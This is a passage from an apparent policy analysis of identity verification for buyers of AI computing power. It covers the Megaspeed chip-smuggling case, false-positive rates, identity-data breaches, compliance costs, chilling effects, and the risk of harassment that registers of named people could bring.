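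Singapore's public company register lists Swiftdata as Megaspeed's sole shareholder and the same Singaporean as the only director of both companies. A reporter who went to Swiftdata's registered address in November 2026 found an interior design firm that had been there for more than four years, according to The Straits Times' *Swiftdata, owner of Nvidia-linked Megaspeed, lists address occupied by interior design firm*. The design firm's co-founder had never heard of Swiftdata. The only listed officer of Megaspeed's American and Australian affiliates had given the address of a newsagent's shop in rural Victoria as a home address, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Megaspeed's links to rural Australian store raise fresh questions in Nvidia scandal*.

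Megaspeed still passed formal checks. Its auditors gave it clean opinions. According to UA.News' *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China*, Nvidia said in December 2025 that an internal review had found no diversion, and that Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders and operated entirely outside China. But C4ADS, working from corporate records, describes a network of ultimate owners who may have ties to China. Public evidence does not establish which account is right.

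Nvidia's answer could be accurate and still miss Megaspeed's ties to Alibaba, a Chinese technology company. Alibaba was Megaspeed's largest customer, UA.News reports, citing the *Financial Times*. An Alibaba subsidiary, Apex, had also lent money to Megaspeed's Malaysian arm, Speedmatrix, which pledged its whole business as security, according to *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Customers and lenders need not own any shares. The Commerce draft's "substantial control" test might cover a lender with that much security, depending on the terms of the loan, but a seller that looked only for shareholders above 25 percent would have missed it.

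Asking who used the chips would have revealed more than asking who owned the company. The November 2026 rule moves towards asking about use, and the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), advises suppliers that they may now need to know their customers' customers. Renting to Alibaba before that rule was not necessarily illegal. On the bureau's reading of its older rules, legality may depend on whether Alibaba used more than half of a data centre's computing capacity.

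Other warning signs were financial and physical. Megaspeed's assets rose from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, according to the filings cited in Khaleej Times' *What is Megaspeed?* (2026). Egan and Heim list unexplained funding as a high-risk sign, and growth on that scale would at least have been a reason to ask how it was funded. Tom's Hardware reported in December 2025 that Bloomberg's reporters had found gaps between the hardware Megaspeed had imported and the data-centre capacity it had declared. US officials have said that their own investigation began in 2024, when they noticed suspicious activity while monitoring for diverted chips, and they did not credit a customer check.

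The customer records became useful once officials had a suspect. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for its records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. The next month Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and American and Singaporean officers visited Megaspeed and interviewed Huang. Supporters of identification can fairly cite these steps, because an investigator needs a customer's name to request its sales records.

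But blocking a named company does not block buyers using other names. Speedmatrix kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight months after June 2025, according to a *New York Times* report described in Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*. Nvidia replied that the Commerce Department had given permission to supply Megaspeed. On 23 November 2026, Commerce put Megaspeed on the Entity List, along with six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, including Apex. Alibaba says that Apex has never diverted restricted chips and that it will challenge the listing.

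### Why most flagged customers would be innocent

Even a good check produces mostly false alarms when the people it targets are rare. Suppose a provider has 10,000 customers, of whom 10 are illicit. Its check flags 90 percent of the illicit customers and wrongly flags 2 percent of the lawful ones:

- Illicit customers flagged: 10 × 0.90 = 9
- Lawful customers flagged: 9,990 × 0.02 ≈ 200

About 4 percent of the 209 flagged customers are illicit, so if the provider closed every flagged account, it would lose 22 lawful customers for each illicit one. If it instead had enough staff to investigate all 209, and they cleared 95 percent of the lawful customers and wrongly cleared one illicit customer in ten, about 8 illicit and 10 lawful customers would remain flagged.

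A detection rate of 90 percent is also a generous assumption. Illicit customers prepare for the check, and a front company with genuine papers may pass as easily as a lawful customer. If the check caught only 30 percent of illicit customers, the provider would find three and still flag 200 lawful ones.

Now apply the original check to 100 very large buyers. The result depends on how many of them are illicit:

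| Pool | Illicit customers | Illicit customers flagged | Lawful customers flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 customers | 10 | 9 | 200 | 4% |
| 100 very large buyers | 1 | 0.9 | 2 | 31% |
| 100 very large buyers, with illicit customers as rare as in the first pool | 0.1 on average | 0.09 | 2 | 4% |

Flags are correct more often in the second row only because one buyer in 100 is illicit, instead of one in 1,000; the check itself is no more accurate in the smaller pool. It's plausible that barred companies make up a larger share of the biggest buyers, since a company that can't buy chips openly has a strong reason to rent them in bulk, but whether they do is unknown.

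The smaller pool does reduce the amount of work. An investigator could follow up two or three flags properly, and a lawful buyer might clear its name in days. This advantage would disappear if a government lowered its threshold as training got cheaper and the pool grew from 100 buyers to 10,000. With only 100, an agency could do without flags and send someone to every registered address. A visit to Swiftdata's address would have led to the interior design firm.

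## What recording identities does to lawful users

If 10 of a provider's 10,000 customers use its computing power illicitly, 99.9 percent of its identity files describe people who have done nothing wrong. Someone could steal these people's documents or use them for another purpose, and they may pay for the checks through higher prices. Some may drop a lawful project to avoid registering.

### Stolen identity documents

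Coinbase, the largest US cryptocurrency exchange, has to check its customers' identities much as a bank does. In May 2025 it disclosed that hackers had bribed support workers outside the United States to copy customer records. Encryption does little against this method, because support workers have to open customers' files to do their jobs. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Coinbase told Maine's attorney general the breach affected 69,461 customers and dated from 26 December 2024. Coinbase said it discovered the breach on 11 May 2025, the day the attackers emailed to demand $20 million, although its letter to customers credited its own monitoring with the discovery.

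According to Coinbase's *Notice of Data Breach*, the workers may have taken names, birth dates, home addresses, images of government identity documents, account balances and transaction histories. They did not get passwords, but a caller who knows a customer's balance and address can pose as Coinbase staff and persuade the customer to send money. Coinbase promised to reimburse retail customers tricked in this way.

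Coinbase's *Q2 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025) reports $307 million in expenses from the theft in one quarter, or about $4,400 for each customer affected. Bloomberg's *Coinbase Says Former Agent Arrested In India Over Exchange Hack* (2025) reports an arrest that December. Employees of TaskUs, a Texas contractor, allegedly took the bribes, and a lawsuit accuses the company of failing to protect the data. Perera's *TaskUs Trims Claims From Coinbase Breach Suit* (2026) reports that a federal judge dismissed some of the claims in July 2026. Coinbase has since confirmed a separate case in which a contractor looked at about 30 customers' data without permission, according to TechRadar's *Coinbase reveals insider breach did take place, customer info compromised*.

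The chat service Discord also lost identity documents through customer support. Some users had sent in photos of their IDs to appeal a decision about their age, and a contractor, 5CA, reviewed them. Discord's *Update on a Security Incident Involving Third-Party Customer Service* (2025) says that an intruder who wanted a ransom may have seen the ID photos of about 70,000 users. SecurityWeek's *Discord Says 70,000 Users Had IDs Exposed in Recent Data Breach* reports that the hackers claimed to have more than 2 million photos. BeyondMachines (2025) reports that the hackers said they had used a support agent's account, while 5CA denied that anyone had compromised its systems.

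Four months later, Discord announced that users would have to verify their age for full access to the service. Users brought up the breach, and within a day Discord said that most of them would not need to upload an ID (Gioino, 2026, *Discord distances itself from Peter Thiel–backed verification software*). Discord also said that its vendors deleted documents quickly, in most cases immediately, but according to an archived help page, Persona, a vendor it was testing, could keep them for up to seven days. Persona's chief executive said it had deleted them immediately, but a user who had uploaded a passport had no way to check this.

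A much larger theft came to light in September 2026. IDScan.net, a Louisiana company, scans driving licences for car rental firms, cannabis shops and other businesses. KrebsOnSecurity (2026), a security news site, found a criminal service called Nexus that advertised more than 153 million licence scans from the United States and Canada. The site's author, Brian Krebs, searched the database for friends and relatives, with their permission, and found nine. All had been travelling on or near the date of their scan, and several had rented cars from Hertz, an IDScan.net customer.

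IDScan.net confirmed that an intruder had been in part of its cloud storage from early April until 2 September. Whittaker (2026) reports in *IDScan confirms hackers stole millions of driver's licenses during data breach* that the company put the number of people affected at 13 to 15 million. It did not explain how it reached that figure, which is less than a tenth of the number of scans advertised, though repeat scans of the same people might account for some of the gap. The company also hasn't said how the intruder got in. It later restricted or shut down some of its application programming interfaces (the connections customers' software uses to reach its systems), which Whittaker suggests may be a clue.

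Nexus went offline after the Krebs report, and the FBI opened an investigation. *Multiple Class Action Lawsuits Filed Against IDScan* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that several victims had sued within a week. Members of Congress later questioned IDScan.net and four other identity-checking companies about how they protect and share data and how long they keep it.

The theft was so large partly because IDScan.net kept old records. KrebsOnSecurity's *Lawmakers Probe Data Security at ID Verification Firms* (2026) found that the company stored every record by default, and that customers on its cheapest plan could not change the setting. Krebs's own scan dated from June 2025, ten months before the intruder got in, according to the company. If the company is right, deleting the scan after his car rental would have kept it from being stolen. The thieves, however, claimed they had been copying data for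 more than a year. The Industry Group, which tracks the ID verification business, looked at 26 vendors and found that ten published nothing about how long they keep ID images.

Identity records can also be exposed without a break-in. *Data leak at digital identity verification provider exposes 1 billion records* (Bîzgă, 2026) reports that in November 2025, researchers found about 1 billion records from 26 countries in an open database that appeared to belong to IDMerit, another identity-checking company. IDMerit disputes the report, and Biometric Update notes that nobody has publicly confirmed that criminals collected the data. Security Affairs' *88 ID Verification Breaches Show the Cost of Collecting Identity Data* describes a count of 88 incidents, 37 of them between January 2024 and August 2026. The count can't show whether identity checks have become riskier, because companies were also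 running far more checks.

None of these companies sold compute, but cloud providers also employ support staff and may hire outside firms to check documents. A provider that checked only its 100 largest customers would hold documents on perhaps a few thousand people, so it would be a less tempting target than IDScan.net. Those people would be richer on average, and a thief who learned their home addresses could target them in person as well as defraud them. The Commerce draft, which covered every foreign customer, would have created far larger collections.

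Theft also weakens identity checks. Some of the stolen scans include infrared and ultraviolet images of security features that document readers look for. Experts told KrebsOnSecurity that forgers could use these images as templates for licences that pass automated checks. NSTAC expected identity checks to increase demand for stolen identities, and the IDScan.net breach shows that thieves can get those identities from a company that runs the checks.

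### Other uses of the files

Governments can lawfully obtain identity files and use them for purposes unrelated to why they were collected. In 2016, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, asked the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase for records on all of its American customers from 2013 to 2015, about half a million people. The agency had noticed that only 800 to 900 taxpayers a year were reporting gains or losses on bitcoin. Coinbase contested the demand in court, and in November 2017 a federal judge narrowed it to customers who had moved at least $20,000 in a year through one type of transaction. The IRS received the names, birth dates, addresses and transactions of about 14,000 people.

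Most of those customers had given Coinbase their details to satisfy anti-money-laundering rules, and the agency did not suspect any of them by name. Many readers will still think the agency's use of the records was fair, since people owe tax on their gains. A compute provider's files would be useful to other agencies in the same way. A tax inspector might want to know who was paying for Tarn Biologics' chips, and an immigration officer might want the engineer's login records, which could show which country the engineer was working from.

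Legal limits on data sharing help, but governments can find ways around them. American tax law has strict confidentiality rules, and for decades the IRS encouraged immigrants without legal status to file returns. In April 2025 the Treasury agreed to give immigration authorities some taxpayers' addresses. The authorities requested addresses for about 1.28 million people, and the IRS supplied about 47,000 that August. A federal judge halted the sharing in November, but the authorities already had those addresses. A confidential compute registry would carry the same risk, because the people in it would depend on restraint from later officials as well as from those who set it up.

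The prospect of US access to identity records may be enough to deter foreign customers from American cloud companies. Voci (2024), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, warned that European regulators already distrusted these companies because US agencies can demand data from them. Voci argued that a rule that appeared to give the US government more access would help European politicians who want to keep American providers out. The Chamber represents some of those providers, so it has an interest in the argument, but a European company choosing where to rent computing power could still reasonably take the rule into account.

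Private litigants would also want these records. When Commerce was planning its rule, the Motion Picture Association, which represents Hollywood studios, urged it to define cloud services broadly. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition complained that the association's definition would cover domain registration, online advertising and payment processing. Studios have long tried to identify the operators of pirate websites, and better customer records at hosting companies would make that easier. A novelist who believed that an anonymous group had trained a model on pirated books could sue the unknown developers and subpoena whoever rented them the chips.

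A provider has billing records even without an identity rule, so a litigant can already learn something about a customer through a subpoena. Mandatory verification makes those records more reliable, and a retention rule ensures that they still exist when the subpoena arrives. This helps people with good claims, but it also helps a company that sues mainly to identify its critics or competitors.

A more speculative risk is that employers could learn what their staff do in their own time. An engineer who rents chips for a side project may not want their employer to know, but anyone could find their name in a public register that listed names. A record held by the provider would normally stay private unless an employer obtained it in a lawsuit over trade secrets.

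Some vendors that check customers' identities also sell services to employers. Gioino reports that Persona offers 269 kinds of check, including searches of watchlists and of news reports linking a person to crimes such as terrorism. Its chief executive, Rick Song, said that the checks are optional and that no client needs all of them. He also denied that the company links facial data to financial records or police databases. Gioino does not describe any case in which Persona used data from one client's check to benefit another. The concern is that one company can be in a position to do so, and outsiders can see little of what it does.

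### What the checks cost

The US Department of Commerce estimated in 2024 that one identity check would take 20 minutes and cost $39. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition put the cost at $500 to $4,500, citing a 2022 survey of banks by Fenergo. The banks in that survey took 31 to 210 days to finish a review.

Fenergo sells software that speeds up customer checks at banks, so it benefits when manual checks look slow and expensive. The Commerce draft also asked for much less than a bank's review of a corporate client, which may involve examining where the client's money came from, screening its directors for political connections and assessing the risk of the relationship. The 31 to 210 days measure how long a client waits, including time when nobody is working on the file.

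At Commerce's implied rate of $117 an hour, the survey's range of costs would cover four to 38 hours of work. That is plausible for tracing the owners of a multinational company but far too much for confirming a student's identity. Stripe, a payments company, has advertised automated document checks at $1.50 each.

The industry's own lobbyists disagree about whether banks are a fair comparison. Voci told Commerce not to compare bank checks with cloud checks, because cloud companies lack the international standards that banks have. Voci was arguing that a rule copied from banking wouldn't work, but the same objection applies to cost figures taken from banks. Yet later in the same letter, Voci cited the large compliance teams at financial institutions as a sign of what cloud companies would face.

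Commerce's figure may be about right for an individual with a passport, but it looks far too low for a company like Tarn, one of whose owners holds shares through another company. The coalition says cloud providers rarely, if ever, ask customers who owns them. The US remote-access rule of November 2026 pushes foreign data centres to trace indirect ownership like Tarn's, and the bank figures may be more accurate than Commerce's for that work.

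How much these effects matter depends on the size of the order. The table shows the cost of one check as a share of the rental, assuming the same price as before, $2.50 per chip-hour.

| Rental | Price | Check at $39 | Check at $500 | Check at $4,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A student rents one H100 for ten hours | $25 | 156% | 2,000% | 18,000% |
| A university laboratory rents eight H100s for two weeks | $6,720 | 0.6% | 7% | 67% |
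| Tarn rents 1,000 H100s for six months | $11 million | Under 0.001% | 0.005% | 0.04% |

Even the highest figure is negligible for Tarn, though a 31-day wait would not be. The student's rental costs less than even Commerce's figure. Providers could spread the cost over a customer's later purchases, but many customers who try a service once never come back. A provider might stop offering free trials and very small rentals to foreigners, who would then lose access even though no one had judged them a risk.

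Providers also face a set-up cost that doesn't depend on the number of checks. Commerce assumed that a provider would spend 330 hours a year on its programme, or about $39,000 at the same hourly rate. One coalition member estimated that a smaller company would need at least a year of engineering work and more than $1 million, because existing sign-up systems collect billing information and can't examine passports. The coalition did not publish the calculation or name the member.

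Commerce expected each provider to check between 100 and 1,000 new accounts a year. If the $1 million figure is right, the set-up cost would be between $1,000 and $10,000 per account in the first year. A company with a million new customers would spend $1 per account. A rule that covered everyone would therefore favour the largest cloud companies, several of which also develop AI models. Voci asked Commerce to set lighter duties for smaller providers if it insisted on the checks. A threshold based on the size of the customer's order would do more to spare small providers, since few of them can supply 758 H100s to anyone.

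### India's order to record customers

The coalition predicted that people who value their privacy would respond to identity checks by going without the service, giving false information or moving to a foreign provider. It called this a chilling effect, although strictly the term fits only the first response, in which a lawful activity stops. The coalition offered no data for any of the three.

On 28 April 2022, India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, ordered data centres, cloud companies and providers of virtual private servers and virtual private networks (VPNs) to record their customers' identities. A VPN encrypts a user's internet traffic and sends it through the VPN company's servers, which hides the user's location from websites and hides the sites they visit from their local internet provider. The companies had to record each customer's verified name, address and telephone number, the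 internet addresses assigned to them, the purpose of the rental and the customer's "ownership pattern". They had to keep these records for at least five years after the customer left. Like the Commerce draft, the order set no minimum purchase.

VPN companies objected that they had built their business on not keeping such records. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then a junior technology minister, replied that companies unwilling to follow the rules could leave India. ExpressVPN removed its Indian servers in early June, and Surfshark and NordVPN soon said they would do the same. Proton VPN followed in September, shortly before the duty to verify customers took effect on the 25th.

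Indian users could still use these VPN services after the withdrawals. ExpressVPN and Surfshark offered "virtual" Indian servers, which were in other countries but gave customers an Indian internet address. The order therefore moved the servers beyond the reach of Indian investigators, while many of the users it was aimed at kept using the services. The large cloud companies stayed in India, where they had data centres and many corporate customers who already gave their names on invoices.

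Privacy is the main thing a VPN company sells, so a duty to record customers destroys the product. A company renting 1,000 H100s is buying processing power, and its provider needs its billing details anyway. India's experience is therefore better evidence about small anonymous servers than about large training runs. The withdrawals were also sellers' decisions, so they don't show how many Indian customers gave up on a lawful project because a hosting company had asked for their name and purpose.

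### Wikipedia after the surveillance disclosures

Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) is the best-known attempt to measure users' behaviour. In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents from Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, showing that the agency was collecting internet data on a huge scale. Penney examined whether people then stopped reading about subjects that might make them look suspicious.

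Penney took 48 English-language Wikipedia articles on subjects from a list of terrorism-related words that the Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media. The articles included those on al-Qaeda, the Taliban and car bombs. Penney then compared their monthly page views before and after the disclosures, from January 2012 to August 2014, using an interrupted time series. This method fits a trend to the earlier months and tests whether the level or slope changes at a known date.

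Views had been rising, but they immediately dropped by 20 to 30 percent, depending on the measure, and then continued to fall. Penney repeated the analysis without the article on Hamas, whose readership had jumped during fighting in Gaza, and still found a decline. Wikipedia articles on less sensitive subjects did not show the same pattern.

Legal scholars had good reason to want such a study. Leslie Kendrick, for example, had argued in 2013 that judges' claims about chilling effects rested largely on guesses about how people behave. Penney's results are better than a guess, but they can't prove that fear of surveillance caused the drop. The Boston Marathon bombing took place in April 2013, less than two months before the first disclosures, and interest in terrorism would have faded afterwards anyway. The comparison articles don't rule this out, because the bombing gave readers no similar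 reason to look them up. The data also left out mobile readers, whose numbers were growing, but that probably matters less, since the comparison articles would have lost desktop readers too.

Marthews and Tucker studied Google searches over the same period and found a fall in searches for terms that people thought might get them into trouble with the US government. Two studies of different websites make a coincidence less likely, but both depend on the same month in 2013, so other events at that time could have affected both results.

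Even if surveillance caused the whole drop in Wikipedia views, the chilling effect on large compute orders is likely to be much smaller than 20 percent. A Wikipedia reader gives up very little by skipping an article, while a company that has raised $11 million to train a protein model loses the project if it doesn't rent the chips. The company has also already signed a contract in its own name, whereas the reader expected privacy and then learned that a government might be watching. The effect might be closer to 20 percent for a person deciding whether to spend $25 on an experiment.

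### Which compute users might stay away

Academics usually rent computing power through a university, which puts its own name on the account and has a finance office that can handle the paperwork. They have little to fear from an identity check unless it delays them or a provider turns them away because of their nationality. Students and independent scholars who pay with their own cards face more risk.

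Volunteers who build open models, which anyone can download, have a stronger reason to stay away. Some use pseudonyms, perhaps because of an employer or a hostile government. EleutherAI, a group that formed on Discord in 2020, trained a model called GPT-NeoX-20B on 96 Nvidia A100 chips and released it in 2022. Those chips total about 480,000 TPP, 4 percent of the threshold in the November 2026 rule. Training took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, far below the thresholds in New York and the EU, so none of those rules would have identified the group. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would have required approval and monitoring for the run. India's order would have recorded the customer, its owners and its purpose if the chips had been in an Indian data centre.

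Questions about purpose are a particular problem for AI safety researchers, because a truthful answer could look like a warning sign to a provider's compliance staff. To find out how easily someone could misuse a model, a researcher may strip out its safeguards or test whether it can help with hacking. A well-known laboratory can explain its work, but an independent researcher might expect to lose the account, and so describe the work vaguely or choose a project less likely to raise suspicion.

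Start-ups that keep their plans secret until they have something to sell worry mostly about competitors. Microsoft, Google and Amazon rent out chips and also develop their own models, so a start-up that has to state its purpose may be telling a rival. Renting from a rival already reveals a good deal, because the provider can see how many chips the start-up uses. The risk grows if the start-up has to describe its project in detail, if a chip supplier asks the data centre for its customer list, or if the register is public.

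These are reasons to expect some lawful users to change their behaviour, but they don't show how many would. The evidence from India and Wikipedia concerns other services. A provider could measure the effect directly by introducing identity checks in some countries before others and comparing new accounts, small rentals and abandoned sign-ups. Researchers could use India's deadline of 25 September 2022 to compare small hosting companies there with similar ones in countries without such a rule.

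## Harassment and violence after names are disclosed

Some buyers of compute may worry less about the government than about strangers who learn their names. In April 2026, someone threw a firebomb at a house owned by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and someone else shot at the home of an Indianapolis councillor who supported a data centre. Altman and the councillor were already public figures, but a register could draw attention to people who are unknown outside their companies.

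### Attacks and threats in 2025 and 2026

In November 2025, OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to stay inside after a threat, according to Wired. The company also advised them to take off their badges when leaving and to avoid clothes with its logo. The suspect had visited the company's premises before.

*Criminal Complaint* (Villalobos, 2026) gives the FBI's account of the attack on Altman. At about 3:37 a.m. on 10 April, a man threw a lit bottle of fuel at two neighbouring houses that Altman owns, setting fire to the top of a driveway gate. At about 5 a.m. the same man hit the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and told security staff that he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, there.

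Moreno-Gama was carrying a document with the names and addresses of apparent board members, chief executives and investors in AI. It called for others to kill the executives and investors, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026). Villalobos does not explain where the addresses came from or whether they were correct. No public register of compute buyers existed, so the list must have come from elsewhere. Moreno-Gama has pleaded not guilty.

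State prosecutors charged Moreno-Gama with trying to kill a security guard as well as Altman, according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). The guard was in danger because of where they worked, so keeping their name secret would not have protected them.

In the Indianapolis shooting four days earlier, someone fired 13 shots at the door of Ron Gibson, a city councillor, while he and his eight-year-old son were asleep inside, and left a note reading "No Data Centers". Five days before the shooting, a city commission had approved a $500 million data centre in Gibson's district, which he had publicly supported. Exame's *O sentimento anti-IA pode se tornar uma nova fonte de terrorismo?* (2026) reports that police had made no arrest by late October. It also cites a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, which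 classed both April attacks, in which nobody died, as terrorism but found no link between them and no organisation behind them.

Much less prominent people have received threats. Scripps News' *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* reports that the treasurer of Saline Township, Michigan, announced in tears that she was resigning because of threats over a new data centre. In California, strangers rang Mario Crncic, who owns a construction company, at two and three in the morning to abuse him and his family. They had mistaken the houses his crew was building for a data centre.

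| Target | Already publicly known? | How the attacker or caller found them |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's offices, November 2025 | Yes | The suspect had been there before |
| Ron Gibson's home | Yes, as a councillor who backed the project | Unknown |
| Altman's houses and OpenAI's headquarters | Yes | The FBI affidavit does not explain it |
| Saline Township's treasurer | Locally, as an official | Not reported |
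| Mario Crncic | Probably only locally | Callers mistook the building site; where they got the number is not reported |

Threats are far more common than attacks. CNN reviewed more than 100 police reports from the previous year and found dozens of threats over data centres, very few of which led to violence, according to World Journal's *反對數據中心抗議行動升溫 暴力恐嚇與官員死亡威脅頻傳*. But a false bomb threat in Eagle Mountain, Utah, forced thousands of workers to leave a building site, and police spent hundreds of hours on such cases. The Soufan Center, a security research group, collected posts from X and Reddit between July 2025 and July 2026 and found hundreds with threatening language. Most of the violent posts concerned infrastructure, and few named local officials, according to Tom's Hardware's *Officials nationwide face death threats and gunfire over AI data center projects*.

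These cases suggest that hostile people choose targets they learn about from the news, local politics or seeing a building site. They aren't evidence that a public register of buyers would be safe, because there was no such register to misuse.

### How much risk a register adds

The danger that matters when designing a register is the difference between two risks:

added risk = risk with the register − risk without it

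A register would add almost nothing to the risk Altman faces. Altman is famous, and the press had written about the San Francisco property long before the attack. An attacker would learn nothing from a register entry showing that OpenAI uses a lot of compute.

Tarn Biologics' retired investor holds 35 percent of the company through another company, so a stranger would have no reason to connect this person with AI. A public register of owners would reveal the connection, and nearly all the resulting risk would be new. The list that police found in San Francisco also included investors. Tarn's engineer, who is in the file only for having opened the account, has even less to do with the company's decisions, but an angry reader may not know the difference between a contact person and an executive, just as the people who rang Crncic did not check what he was building.

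The added risk to any one unknown person is probably very small. Suppose each person on a public register had a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of being physically attacked because of it. This figure is invented, since nobody has measured the real one. At that rate, a register of 300 people would lead to about one attack every 330 years, and a register of 300,000 to about three a year. Threats would be more frequent in both cases. The promise that a register will cover only a few large buyers therefore matters for safety as well as privacy.

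Neither the identification rules now in force nor New York's coming law requires the government to publish the names of individual owners or staff. For now, those names would become public mainly through a leak, a lawsuit or a successful freedom-of-information request. A thief who stole the identity documents a provider holds would also get home addresses.

### What happened to people linked to animal research

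Animal research has a longer history of attacks on named people, including investors. From 1999, British activists campaigned to close Huntingdon Life Sciences, which tested drugs and chemicals on animals, partly by frightening its staff, shareholders and suppliers. In February 2001 attackers beat its managing director, Brian Cass, with pickaxe handles outside his home. British directors' home addresses were on a public register at the time, although it isn't clear that the attackers used it.

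In May 2006, anonymous activists wrote to small shareholders of GlaxoSmithKline, a drug company that did business with Huntingdon, and threatened to put their names and addresses online unless they sold their shares. The activists had probably used the company's shareholder register, which included addresses and was open to the public under British law. Most of the recipients would have been unknown to the public and had no say in how GlaxoSmithKline tested its drugs. The company got a court order against publication, and no physical attacks on the recipients seem to have followed. This is the closest precedent for Tarn's investor, because the register probably gave the activists both the names and a way to reach them.

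In the summer of 2008, leaflets left in a Santa Cruz café listed the names and home addresses of University of California scientists. Days later, a firebomb filled one scientist's house with smoke, and the family escaped from an upper floor. Another firebomb destroyed a colleague's car the same morning. The timing suggests that the attackers had seen the leaflets or helped write them, but investigators have not publicly established who the attackers were or where they got the addresses.

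Two years earlier, activists left a firebomb meant for a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, on an elderly neighbour's doorstep, but it failed to go off. An outdated or mistaken address in a register could endanger the wrong household in the same way.

Public-records requests can also expose the names of people in minor roles. People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals, a campaign group, asked the University of Washington for the names of its animal-research oversight committee members. The committee members feared harassment and sued in 2022 to block the release. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled that the First Amendment's protection of association did not cover their official committee work. A contact person named in a government filing might have similar trouble keeping their name private unless the law expressly protected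 it, as New York's does for the contact details on its published list.

### The gun-permit map

In December 2012, days after the school shooting at Sandy Hook, Connecticut, a newspaper in the suburbs north of New York City published an online map of people with pistol permits. The *Journal News* map showed the names and home addresses of tens of thousands of people in two counties. The information was already public, but until then anyone who wanted it had to request it from the county.

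Critics feared that burglars would use the map to find guns and that violent former partners would use it to find people in hiding. The Rockland County sheriff said that jail inmates were taunting guards by reciting the guards' home addresses. In January 2013, burglars targeted gun safes in two homes shown on the map, but police did not establish that the map had led the burglars there.

The best-documented harassment targeted the newspaper's own staff. Bloggers published the journalists' home addresses, and the paper hired armed guards after receiving threats. The paper took the map down that January, after New York passed a law that let permit holders ask to keep their details confidential.

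Acquisti and Tucker later tested the fear of burglary with data from Memphis, Tennessee, where a newspaper had put a searchable list of handgun-permit holders online. Once the list received wide publicity, burglaries fell in postcodes with many permits and rose in those with few. Burglars may have avoided homes where they expected to meet an armed owner. The study covers only one city, and because it compares whole postcodes, it can't show what happened to any particular person on the list. The result may not apply to owners of AI companies, since a burglar could learn from a register that someone was rich, but not whether they were armed.

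### Publishing a name or an address

The Memphis list gave names, ages and postcodes, while the New York map gave home addresses. US federal law makes a similar distinction. In 2025 a man in Santa Monica, California, published the home address of a lawyer working with the US immigration enforcement agency and urged people to make a false emergency call that would send armed police there. He pleaded guilty to doxxing in June 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Santa Monica man pleads guilty to ‘doxing’ ICE official* (2026). In another case, prosecutors had dropped doxxing charges against three protesters after a government agent admitted that the protesters had not published the alleged victim's address. The law the newspaper describes protects federal employees, so Tarn's engineer would have to rely on other laws.

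Leaving home addresses off a register gives the people on it limited protection, because American websites sell home addresses to anyone who has a name to search for. After a gunman killed one Minnesota legislator and wounded another in June 2025, investigators found a list of such websites in the suspect's notes. An address search works best with an unusual name, or with a name combined with an employer and a city. A stranger would find it harder to locate someone listed as "J. Smith, Tarn Biologics" than someone whose entry also gave a middle name, a date of birth and a home town.

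A name alone can be enough for someone with a strong personal motive to find and attack a person, as when a bereaved father traced and killed an air traffic controller in 2004. For most people, publishing a name creates a risk only if somebody then looks for their address, a step that is unnecessary if the address is published too.

### The Texas mining sites

Texas officials have been arguing over whether the locations of large computing sites should be secret too. A 2023 state law requires cryptocurrency mines to register with the Public Utility Commission if they use more than 75 megawatts and can reduce their use on demand. A 75-megawatt site could power roughly 75,000 H100 chips. Tarn's share of a data centre would be far too small to have to register.

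The Public Utility Commission of Texas' *Order Adopting New 16 TAC §25.114*, issued in November 2024, requires each company that registers to name its corporate parent, its principals, a contact person and the owner of the land. MARA, a mining company, objected that the principals' names were unnecessary if the commission already had a contact. The commission kept both requirements, explaining that officials had lost track of who ran some sites when those sites changed hands. It declined to write confidentiality into the rule, saying that the public would not be able to see the online form and that most of the information was already public.

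Reporters then asked for the sites' names, locations, owners and power use. The commission refused, and in May 2025 the state attorney general's office largely sided with the reporters, finding that the commission had failed to identify technical details of any particular vulnerability. In June the commission sued, arguing that terrorists could use the information to plan attacks on the electricity grid, according to The Texas Tribune's *State utility commission sues Texas attorney general to avoid releasing data* (2025). Two energy researchers pointed out that data on power plants, which are critical to the grid, is public. One of them, Joshua Rhodes of the University of Texas, saw some merit in the commission's concern because mines can switch large amounts of demand on and off, but he still favoured publication.

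KSAT's *Texas agency sues to stop release of data center records* (2026) reports that the commission sued again on 5 October 2026, this time over a voluntary survey of data centres and mines. The commission wants to withhold only each site's county and regional water-planning area. It concedes that these reveal little by themselves, but says an attacker could combine them with answers about power, water and cooling to identify the site and its weak points.

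This argument has some force because information scattered across many offices is harder to use than one table, even if every piece is public, as the gun-permit map showed. But the argument is hard to reconcile with the commission's 2024 assurance that most of the registration data was already public. A site of this size is also easy to notice, with its power lines, lights and often loud fans, and people have left bomb threats at data-centre sites without needing to look them up. A Texas county typically covers about 900 square miles, so its name alone would not direct anyone to a building.

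The commission's public arguments are about the grid, not the safety of the principals and contact people on the register. A court could therefore order the release of the sites' locations and power use without deciding whether those people's names should be public.

### Who benefits from secrecy

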